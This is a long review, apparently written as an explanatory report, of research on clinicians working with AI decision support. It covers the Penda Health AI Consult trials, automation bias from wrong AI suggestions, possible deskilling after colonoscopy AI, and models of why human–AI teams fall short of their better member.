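The practical case for giving AI to less experienced clinicians is strongest where they have no specialist to ask. In Kenya, clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide much of the primary care. They treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. GPT-4o reads the clinical officer's notes as they are written and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but has to open and acknowledge a red one, and still makes every decision. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that while the tool was checking her work during a visit, she heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart that she would have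 missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each clinic, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For every 100 visits, about 5.5 fewer had a diagnostic error and about 7 fewer had a treatment error.

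These are large effects for a real clinic, but the reviewers saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewers and supplied several of the authors.

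The tool needed a lot of support from managers. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left the flagged problems unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. After that, the tool had a larger effect on errors.

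A follow-up trial at Penda, published in summer 2026, measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

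Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. At some clinics, the two groups had very different numbers of patients. After adjustment for this imbalance and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped patients a little or not at all. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for clinics where only one patient in 50 had one.

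The quality of decisions did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI (1.28 to 2.36), with almost the same result for treatment plans. These findings agree with the first study. OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis this time, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. The tool made no detectable difference to antibiotic prescribing for fever or to the treatment of high blood pressure.

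Better use of the tool might have produced a larger effect. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 sampled red-alert responses as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and rejected it in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time. The officers had no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial, so the trial probably shows what a clinic could expect from installing AI Consult without the extra coaching.

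Neither Penda study included specialists or visits handled by GPT-4o alone, so they can't show whether clinical officers gain more than specialists would. For these clinics, the more relevant comparison is between AI Consult and no second opinion. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in the trial, less than the roughly 15 cents that the AI group saved on antibiotics. It will be much harder to establish whether it prevents deaths or hospital admissions. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

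## When does AI assistance leave an expert worse off than working alone?

Experts do worse with AI than without it mainly when its advice is wrong. Across all the cases in a study, they have usually done better with AI, because the models corrected more mistakes than they caused. Regular use might also gradually make experts worse at working unaided, but the only direct evidence for this in medicine is one observational study of colonoscopy.

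### Do experts with GPT-4 score below both?

Searches in late 2026 found no medical study reporting that experts given GPT-4 score below both GPT-4 alone and experts who work without it. If that were true, a hospital would get better decisions by removing either the model or the doctor. In the best-known GPT-4 trials, physicians using the model scored below the model alone but not below unaided physicians. Physicians did about as well with AI as without it in both the 2024 diagnostic trial, which tested GPT-4, and the ALLIANCE trial, which tested a rheumatology tool.

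GPT-4 caused a clearer loss in management consulting. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) describes an experiment in which some consultants worked on one company's problems, a topic GPT-4 had little information about. Those who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. Other consultants did creative work, and GPT-4 improved the output of even the above-average ones by 17%. The 19% loss is relative to consultants working alone, so it doesn't show that the GPT-4 users also did worse than GPT-4 by itself.

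In a medical trial with a much better model, AI assistance instead improved accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 clinicians, three quarters of them nephrologists, on difficult kidney cases. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had the right diagnosis among their three answers 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The control group had no reference material, which probably made the benefit look larger, but references would have had to raise the group's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points for it to outperform the clinicians with AI.

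### What happens when the advice is wrong?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

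| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The inexperienced ones were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which could send a healthy woman for more tests.

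The experiment compares right advice with wrong advice and has no unaided condition, so it can't show how far the radiologists fell below their own unaided level. If the wrong suggestions did no harm, the very experienced group would have misread more than half of those 12 mammograms unaided, which seems unlikely unless the mammograms happened to be very hard. The experiment also can't show the size of the effect in ordinary screening, since few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases.

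In the eye-tracking experiment with British breast-screening readers, the readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed when they used it than when they read unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the area was clear. Doctors may find this kind of error harder to guard against than a false alarm, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look again.

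The largest experiment to test both unaided work and deliberately bad AI advice is by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in JAMA in 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in this experiment judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. These clinicians routinely treat such patients, so they count as experts here. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

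A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also trained biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7%, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

The loss was almost four times the gain, so if a hospital's tool behaved like the biased models for one patient in five and like the ordinary model for the rest, the clinicians would have done about as well without it. A bias like this can also be hard to notice in use, because it affects one group of patients and the tool works well for everyone else.

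Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations of the model's predictions help clinicians catch such errors, as many people hope. They randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see only the predictions, according to The Hospitalist. The explanation was a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. When a model predicted heart failure because the patient was overweight, the heatmap highlighted body fat, which should have looked odd to anyone who thought about it.

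Heatmap explanations didn't help much. With them, accuracy under the biased models was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and Healthcare Dive reports that the improvement was not statistically significant. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the model relied on, but the clinician still has to judge whether those parts are relevant. Clinicians in a hurry may see a highlighted X-ray and feel reassured. This is evidence against heatmaps in particular, and written explanations could do better or worse.

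Language models give written reasons and can answer follow-up questions, but their errors can still mislead physicians. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six vignettes and could choose whether to consult a model. For some of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's suggestions on three of the vignettes. These physicians still reasoned less accurately than those who got the unaltered suggestions.

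The course did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It may have helped them somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether the physicians who saw the errors did worse than they would have alone.

Wrong advice from a person seems to be about as harmful as wrong advice from an AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it lowered accuracy by a similar amount. If both sources mislead doctors equally, the AI's error rate should matter more than whether the advice comes from a machine. However, a hospital's doctors may all use the same AI tool, and so all be exposed to the same mistake.

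### How can doctors gain on average and still lose on some cases?

Two rates determine whether a doctor comes out ahead. The correction rate, c, is the share of the doctor's wrong answers that become right after they see the AI's advice. The misleading rate, m, is the share of right answers that become wrong. If the doctor is right on a proportion p of cases unaided, the change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × c − p × m.

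AI assistance corrects some of a doctor's mistakes and turns some of their right answers into wrong ones. A more accurate doctor has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. A doctor who is right half the time gains whenever the share of mistakes corrected is higher than the share of right answers lost. One who is right 90% of the time gains only if it is more than nine times as high. AI assistance can therefore make an expert less accurate and a novice more accurate, even when the expert is much harder to mislead.

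In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured both rates. Their system, PULSE, combines a language model trained further on medical text with searches of the medical literature. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult endocrinology cases, then reviewed PULSE's output and diagnosed them again. Their correction rates ranged from 35.4% to 47.2%, and corrections outweighed harmful switches for all five. Before they saw PULSE's output, their leading diagnosis was right 34.6% of the time on average. Afterwards, each specialist was right between 47.6% and 56.1% of the time.

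Huang and colleagues describe switches from right to wrong answers as rare, but their other figures suggest that such switches were fairly common. If the five specialists had kept all their right answers, even the lowest correction rate would have raised their average to about 58%, higher than any of them scored. The midpoints of the published ranges suggest that the specialists lost about a quarter of the answers they originally had right. This estimate is crude, and some of the apparent losses could come from the program that graded the answers.

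Switching answers the way the juniors did would probably have hurt a better doctor. The study's one senior specialist was right 65.9% of the time alone, compared with 57.3% for PULSE, and did not repeat the cases with its help. At the switching rates estimated for the juniors, the specialist would have lost a few percentage points, whereas the juniors gained about 17.

Senior doctors probably don't change their answers that readily. The nerve specialists studied by De Lorenzo and colleagues were more accurate than GPT-4o, and they avoided losing accuracy by changing few of their answers. Experts may be most at risk when they know less about the model than these specialists did, or when the model has recently been right many times in a row.

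Real mistakes can also be tempting in a way that is hard to imitate with planted ones. PULSE tended to favor rare or elaborate diagnoses on thin evidence. For example, long immobility may raise a patient's blood calcium, and PULSE could take this as a sign of cancer. The suggestion is medically reasonable, and a junior specialist who had not thought of cancer might well feel obliged to take it seriously.

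Bentegeac and colleagues found far less harm in their nephrology trial. GPT-5 had the right diagnosis for 178 of the answers that clinicians initially got wrong, and the clinicians corrected 85 of them. Of the 69 initially correct answers, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk from a wrong suggestion may be higher than one in 69. Clinicians could also add GPT-5's suggestion to a list of three diagnoses, whereas the PULSE figures above count only the leading one.

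### Does regular use of AI make experts worse without it?

All of these experiments measure harm while the AI is in use. Deskilling, a loss of unaided ability after regular work with AI, would affect doctors when the tool is unavailable and also make them worse at noticing its mistakes.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the live video of the bowel. The AI was then active on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

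The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%) afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

But the mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. If the patients from the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even with no change in how the doctors worked.

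Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. The patients seen after that also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. Both points are good reasons to take the result seriously, but adjustment can only account for recorded factors, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

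In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI. This was more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months, but less than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Perhaps the doctors' own detection had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the AI gave its usual modest help. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it may also be due to chance.

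The fall was also uneven. Among the 14 male endoscopists, the detection rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Among the five women, it went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate fell most at the two centres where it started highest, and at one of them it dropped 12.1 points from 39.7%. Some of this looks like regression to the mean, with unusually good months followed by ordinary ones. That can explain why the highest rates fell most, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate fell at all four centres, since low starting rates should have tended to rise.

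Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than deskilled, having got used to a system that pointed out polyps for them. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse of attention would be just as bad for the patient, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

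There may be a hint of the same effect in the nephrology trial. Before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, clinicians in the AI group included the right diagnosis among their answers 25.4% of the time, 12 percentage points below the control group. They may have put less effort into their first answer because they knew they could revise it. But the control group had more years of experience, and participants chose how many cases to complete, so the gap could have nothing to do with effort.

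The same journal published several letters responding to the Polish study in December 2025. In one of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but object to the alarm about it. They describe it as "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a job less once a tool reliably takes it over, and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend practising regularly without AI and monitoring performance separately with and without it.

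This is a reasonable view of what hospitals should do, but the study provides no evidence that the doctors became better at anything else. It did not record how long they spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they inspect the bowel. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov argued that the problem could be worse than measured because the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and can also lead to cancer.

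In their reply, the Polish researchers agreed that the effect might be larger for serrated lesions, but said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give a definitive answer. They also repeated their concern that earlier trials compared AI-assisted colonoscopy with unassisted colonoscopy by doctors who may have used AI on other days. If using AI makes those doctors worse without it, the control group does worse than it otherwise would, and the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI.

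A large American study avoids most of this problem because it randomised whole facilities. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared Veterans Health Administration facilities with and without AI devices. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 269 endoscopists at 42 facilities with the devices and 547 at 97 facilities without them. Detection was significantly higher where the devices were available, whatever the endoscopist's skill level. So if working with AI did weaken these doctors' own detection, its help more than made up for the loss. The study does not show how well they would have done if they had lost access to the devices.

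*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested people on cancer diagnosis after taking the AI away, and found no loss. People who had AI only during training were right 71.0% of the time when they later worked without it, compared with 67.8% for people who never had it. They also caught slightly more of the cancers than people who trained without AI and then used it for the task (74.7% against 70.6%). People can evidently learn something from practising with AI. But a short training period is very different from months of routine work in which the AI is always there and nobody is trying to learn.

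Sánchez searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 and found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, as does Omer Ahmad of University College London in a commentary described by The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. The American facilities would be a good place to start. If those with the devices switched them off for a few weeks, researchers could compare their endoscopists with endoscopists who had never had the devices, over the same weeks and with similar patients.

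## Why does a human-AI team so often fall short of its better member?

When a person and an AI disagree, the person has to decide which answer to trust, and people often decide wrongly, rejecting some correct advice and accepting some that is wrong. How much these mistakes hurt the team's accuracy depends on how often only one of the two is right, so the same habits can leave a novice far more accurate than they would be alone and an expert slightly less accurate. Experiments have begun to show which mistakes people make. Radiologists, for instance, give an AI's evidence too little weight, but they also treat it as new information when much of it comes from the X-ray they have just read.

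### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose the same 100 cases, and the doctor then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decision. Assume that the final answer is always one of the two, and that the doctor never changes an answer the AI agrees with. Then

team score = both right + (only AI right × how often the doctor yields there) + (only doctor right × how often the doctor holds firm there).

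The table shows three hypothetical doctors working with an AI that is right on 85 cases. When a doctor and the AI disagree, each doctor adopts the AI's answer 50% of the time if the AI is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong, so all three have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

| | Novice | Doctor as accurate as the AI | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 77 | 80 |
| Only the AI right | 35 | 8 | 5 |
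| Only the doctor right | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Doctor alone | 55 | 85 | 92 |
| AI alone | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Team | 71 | 86.6 | 90.9 |

The novice's team score is 50 + (35 × 0.5) + (5 × 0.7) = 71, which is 16 points better than the novice alone but 14 points short of the AI. The team falls short mostly because the novice rejected half of the 35 answers that only the AI had right. To match the AI, the novice would have to accept 90% of them.

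The expert ends up with 80 + (5 × 0.5) + (12 × 0.7) = 90.9 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 92 they get alone, because the AI can correct only five of their mistakes but is wrong in 12 cases that they would have gotten right. The expert would break even by yielding to the AI in about 21% of those 12 cases instead of 30%.

The doctor who is exactly as accurate as the AI does better with it than either would alone, because the two make different mistakes. With this habit, the team beats both members whenever the number of cases only the AI gets right is between 0.6 and 1.4 times the number only the doctor gets right. In medicine, people and AI do seem to make some of the different mistakes this requires. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 vignettes in which people and AI systems made systematically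 different errors.

### When can a team fall below both its members?

If a doctor who disagrees with the AI defers to it equally often whether it is right or wrong, the team's score is a weighted average of the doctor's and the AI's scores. Settling every disagreement by coin toss, for example, would put the team halfway between the two on average. If the doctor defers more often when the AI is right, the team scores above that weighted average. The team can therefore score below both members only if the doctor defers more often when the AI is wrong.

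Suppose a doctor and an AI are both right on 80 cases, only the AI is right on 10, and only the doctor is right on eight. When they disagree, the doctor accepts the AI's answer 40% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The team gets 80 + 4 + 3.2 = 87.2 cases right, compared with 88 for the doctor alone and 90 for the AI alone.

Even with judgement this bad, the team does worse than both the doctor and the AI only if the two are closely matched. At these rates, the number of cases that only the AI gets right must be between two thirds and one and a half times the number that only the doctor gets right. A novice would still do better with a much better AI than alone.

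In experiments, people have usually done better than chance at choosing between their own answer and an AI's. When an AI adviser contradicted laypeople about COVID-19 claims, they switched to its answer more often when they were wrong than when they were right. In the nephrology trial, clinicians using GPT-5 corrected many of their mistakes and abandoned almost no right answers. It is therefore unsurprising that no known medical study has found experts using GPT-4 scoring below both GPT-4 alone and unaided experts. That could still happen if an AI's mistakes were more persuasive than its correct answers.

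### What breaks the assumptions?

The final answer can differ from both the doctor's original answer and the AI's. A wrong suggestion from the AI can remind a doctor of the right diagnosis. A doctor writing a list of diagnoses or a management plan can also combine the AI's ideas with their own, as the physicians who used GPT-5.4 could have done.

The arithmetic also depends on the doctor's own answer being the one they would have given without the AI. The British breast-screening readers spent less time looking at cancers the AI had left unmarked, so they may never have formed the opinion they would have reached alone.

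The AI can also perform worse in a team than it does alone. In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition less often in conversations with users than when they were given the full written scenario, so some of the shortfall arose before users had any advice to accept or reject.

If the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, the AI's agreement may also persuade the doctor to skip a test that would have exposed it. Counting right answers on a fixed set of cases does not measure this harm.

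### Does it matter which member is stronger?

In the 106 experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, human-AI teams did worse on average than their better member, by a Hedges' g of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams outperformed both members by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) when the AI was better.

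Much of this shortfall is expected from the arithmetic. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, it alone is right in most of their disagreements, so a person who keeps their own answer usually gets the case wrong. The gain in experiments where people were stronger than the AI is more informative. The hypothetical expert lost a point by consulting a weaker AI, so the people in these experiments must, on average, have either judged the AI's advice better than that expert did or had a smaller lead over the AI.

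Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The hotel reviews and bird pictures in their paper fit this idea. With the hotel reviews, someone who yielded to the AI in 78% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would have matched the team's 69% accuracy, so the team could have got this result without any skill at judging the advice.

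If people in the bird task had yielded to the AI indiscriminately, the team would have scored somewhere between the AI's 73% and the 81% that people scored alone. The team scored 90%, so people must have accepted good advice much more readily than bad, or found answers that neither they nor the AI had given alone. The mammography experiment also suggests that people who are good at a task are better at judging advice, because the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. The review did not test this idea directly, though, and such people may differ in other ways.

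Comparing a team with its better member makes the team look slightly worse than it is, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited more from chance in that experiment. This bias can't explain the gains teams made where people were stronger than the AI, because it counts against the team there too.

The kind of task also mattered. Teams did worse than their better member by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Diagnosis usually means choosing one answer over another, whereas someone writing a text can combine the best parts of both versions. A treatment plan is somewhere in between.

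Most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate the leading language models, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems. But Vaccaro and colleagues still found a shortfall in their October 2026 update on generative AI, though it shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 when they left out eight outliers among the 54 experiments. Compared with working alone, people also gained more when the AI was the stronger member. Neither review can show that relative strength caused these differences, because experiments with strong AI systems also differ from the others in their tasks and participants.

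### How do radiologists weigh an AI's evidence?

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts use advice by asking 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-rays. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

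The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical formula that combined its estimates with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, which shows that they could use extra information and often had some that the AI lacked.

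Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people revise a probability. The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log-odds after advice = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log-odds before advice.

A perfect reasoner would give full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to their own opinion (d = 1), and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (b = 0.26) and their own opinion almost full weight (d = 0.88).

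Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of fluid around the lungs, and independent evidence from the AI should raise this to 50%. With the weights above, the radiologist would raise it only to about 30%. If this were the only error, the AI would still help, because the radiologist's estimate would move in the right direction.

The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. This error can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. A radiologist who treats that estimate as separate evidence will think it supports the diagnosis, because 30% is well above the usual 10%, and with the weights above will go up to 67%. But the AI's estimate reflects the same shadow, and a figure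 as low as 30% suggests that the radiologist read too much into it, so the radiologist's estimate should probably have gone down.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent. Error here is the distance between the radiologist's estimated probability and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
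|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and no further than it should go | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves it the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

AI assistance greatly improved a quarter of the readings, but smaller losses in the rest cancelled those gains. The AI mostly helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Middling estimates are easy to misread, as in the shadow example, and radiologists raised their own probabilities when they saw AI estimates between 20% and 60%.

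These findings describe typical behaviour, but 48% of the radiologists did improve with AI. Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict who benefits, but their data come from the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Agarwal and colleagues also did not preregister their method for choosing between models. That matters less for the lack of an average benefit, which does not depend on the model.

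Another experiment suggests that the formula may describe people's reasoning only roughly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants stated a probability, saw whether an AI rated the person "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. Before the advice, participants were right 61% of the time, and the AI was right 76%.

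Participants left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Much of this was harmless, because the AI often agreed with them. When it contradicted them, they tended to move their estimate part of the way towards 50%. Under the simplest rule that fitted well, someone who was 90% sure that a person was under 21 would still be about 68% sure after the AI contradicted them, so their answer would stay the same.

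This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in how people revised their estimates, compared with 42% for the kind of formula that Agarwal and colleagues used. Laypeople guessing ages from a one-line verdict may reason differently from radiologists who see a probability. Still, it seems safer to treat 0.26 as a summary of how little the radiologists revised their estimates than as a description of how they reasoned.

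### How can a better AI make a team worse?

Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and it can mislead a doctor. For example, a shadow on an X-ray counts two points in favour of pneumonia and the patient's history counts three points against it, so the doctor rightly rules pneumonia out. An AI that has only the X-ray recommends diagnosing pneumonia because of the same shadow. If the doctor adds two more points for the AI's opinion, the total goes from −1 to +1, and the doctor wrongly diagnoses pneumonia even though the AI has added no new evidence.

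Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, published a general model of this mistake in November 2026. It covers yes-or-no decisions in which the person and the AI each have a set of cues, such as the shadow and the history. Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Trust, t, is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. If h and a are the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, a person who neglects the overlap has a signal-to-noise ratio of

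r = (h + t·a) / √(2(h + t²·a + 2·t·a·λ)).

The team's accuracy is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below r, so it rises with r. The last term under the square root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice, and it is zero when the human and the AI share no evidence.

A nearly useless AI has so little evidence that it hardly affects the person. A somewhat better one has more, but if the person already had most of it, the main effect is that they count more evidence twice. Only a considerably better AI adds enough new evidence to make up for this.

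For example, take a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully, and already has 90% of the AI's cues. Under the formula, the team's accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1% as the AI's own accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. The team's accuracy then recovers, but the team beats both members only while the AI is right between about 74% and 77% of the time. Above that, the AI does better alone.

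With trust at 1, the formula implies that double-counting leaves a person at most about 1.4 percentage points worse off than working alone. That is too little to explain the 11-point fall among clinicians who used deliberately biased models, although those models also broke the assumption that the AI's evidence is sound. Excessive trust makes the loss larger. In this version of the model, the team never does worse than both members, so correlation neglect alone could not explain a team that does.

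Too little trust can protect people from the harm of double-counting. Double-counting can make a team worse than the person alone only if the share of the AI's cues that overlap with the person's is greater than 1 − t/2, where t is the person's trust in the AI. This threshold is one half when trust is 1 and seven eighths when trust is 0.25. But a distrustful person wastes more of a strong AI's advice, so the AI alone overtakes the team sooner. In an earlier version of the theory, Amin and colleagues argue that if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the team.

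Kong and colleagues tested their model on ChatBench, a set of experiments in which online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after consulting a language model. They analyzed 2,199 answers from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI. Workers who used GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Those who used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, did about as well as that model alone.

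The team fell short with GPT-4o mainly because the workers trusted it too little. They gave its evidence an estimated weight of only 0.285, close to the radiologists' 0.26, though the two models define this weight slightly differently. The workers still followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, because many had so little evidence of their own that GPT-4o's evidence, even at this low weight, was enough to change their answer. A statistical rule that properly weighted the workers' and GPT-4o's evidence would have followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised the team's accuracy to 87.7%.

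The same rule would have made the Llama teams 1.4 points worse. It used only the worker's confidence and the model's usual accuracy on the question, while the workers could read the reply and judge its reasoning. That judgement evidently helped when the model was weaker.

ChatBench is a poor test of the model's most striking prediction, that a better AI can make a team worse. The estimated overlap between the users' evidence and the AI's was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far too low for double-counting to do much harm, and the data ruled out users ignoring the overlap completely. The results support undertrust as a cause of the shortfall, but they don't show the predicted effect. Radiologists and an AI that examine the same X-ray probably share much more of their evidence, so the chest X-ray experiment would be a better test.

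A better AI can also make a team worse by making people careless. Margondai and colleagues describe a field experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. The better AI changed the recruiters' habits, not just the mix of cases in the disagreement arithmetic. It matters whether doctors react the same way, because their tools keep improving.

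### Why do people under-rely on good advice?

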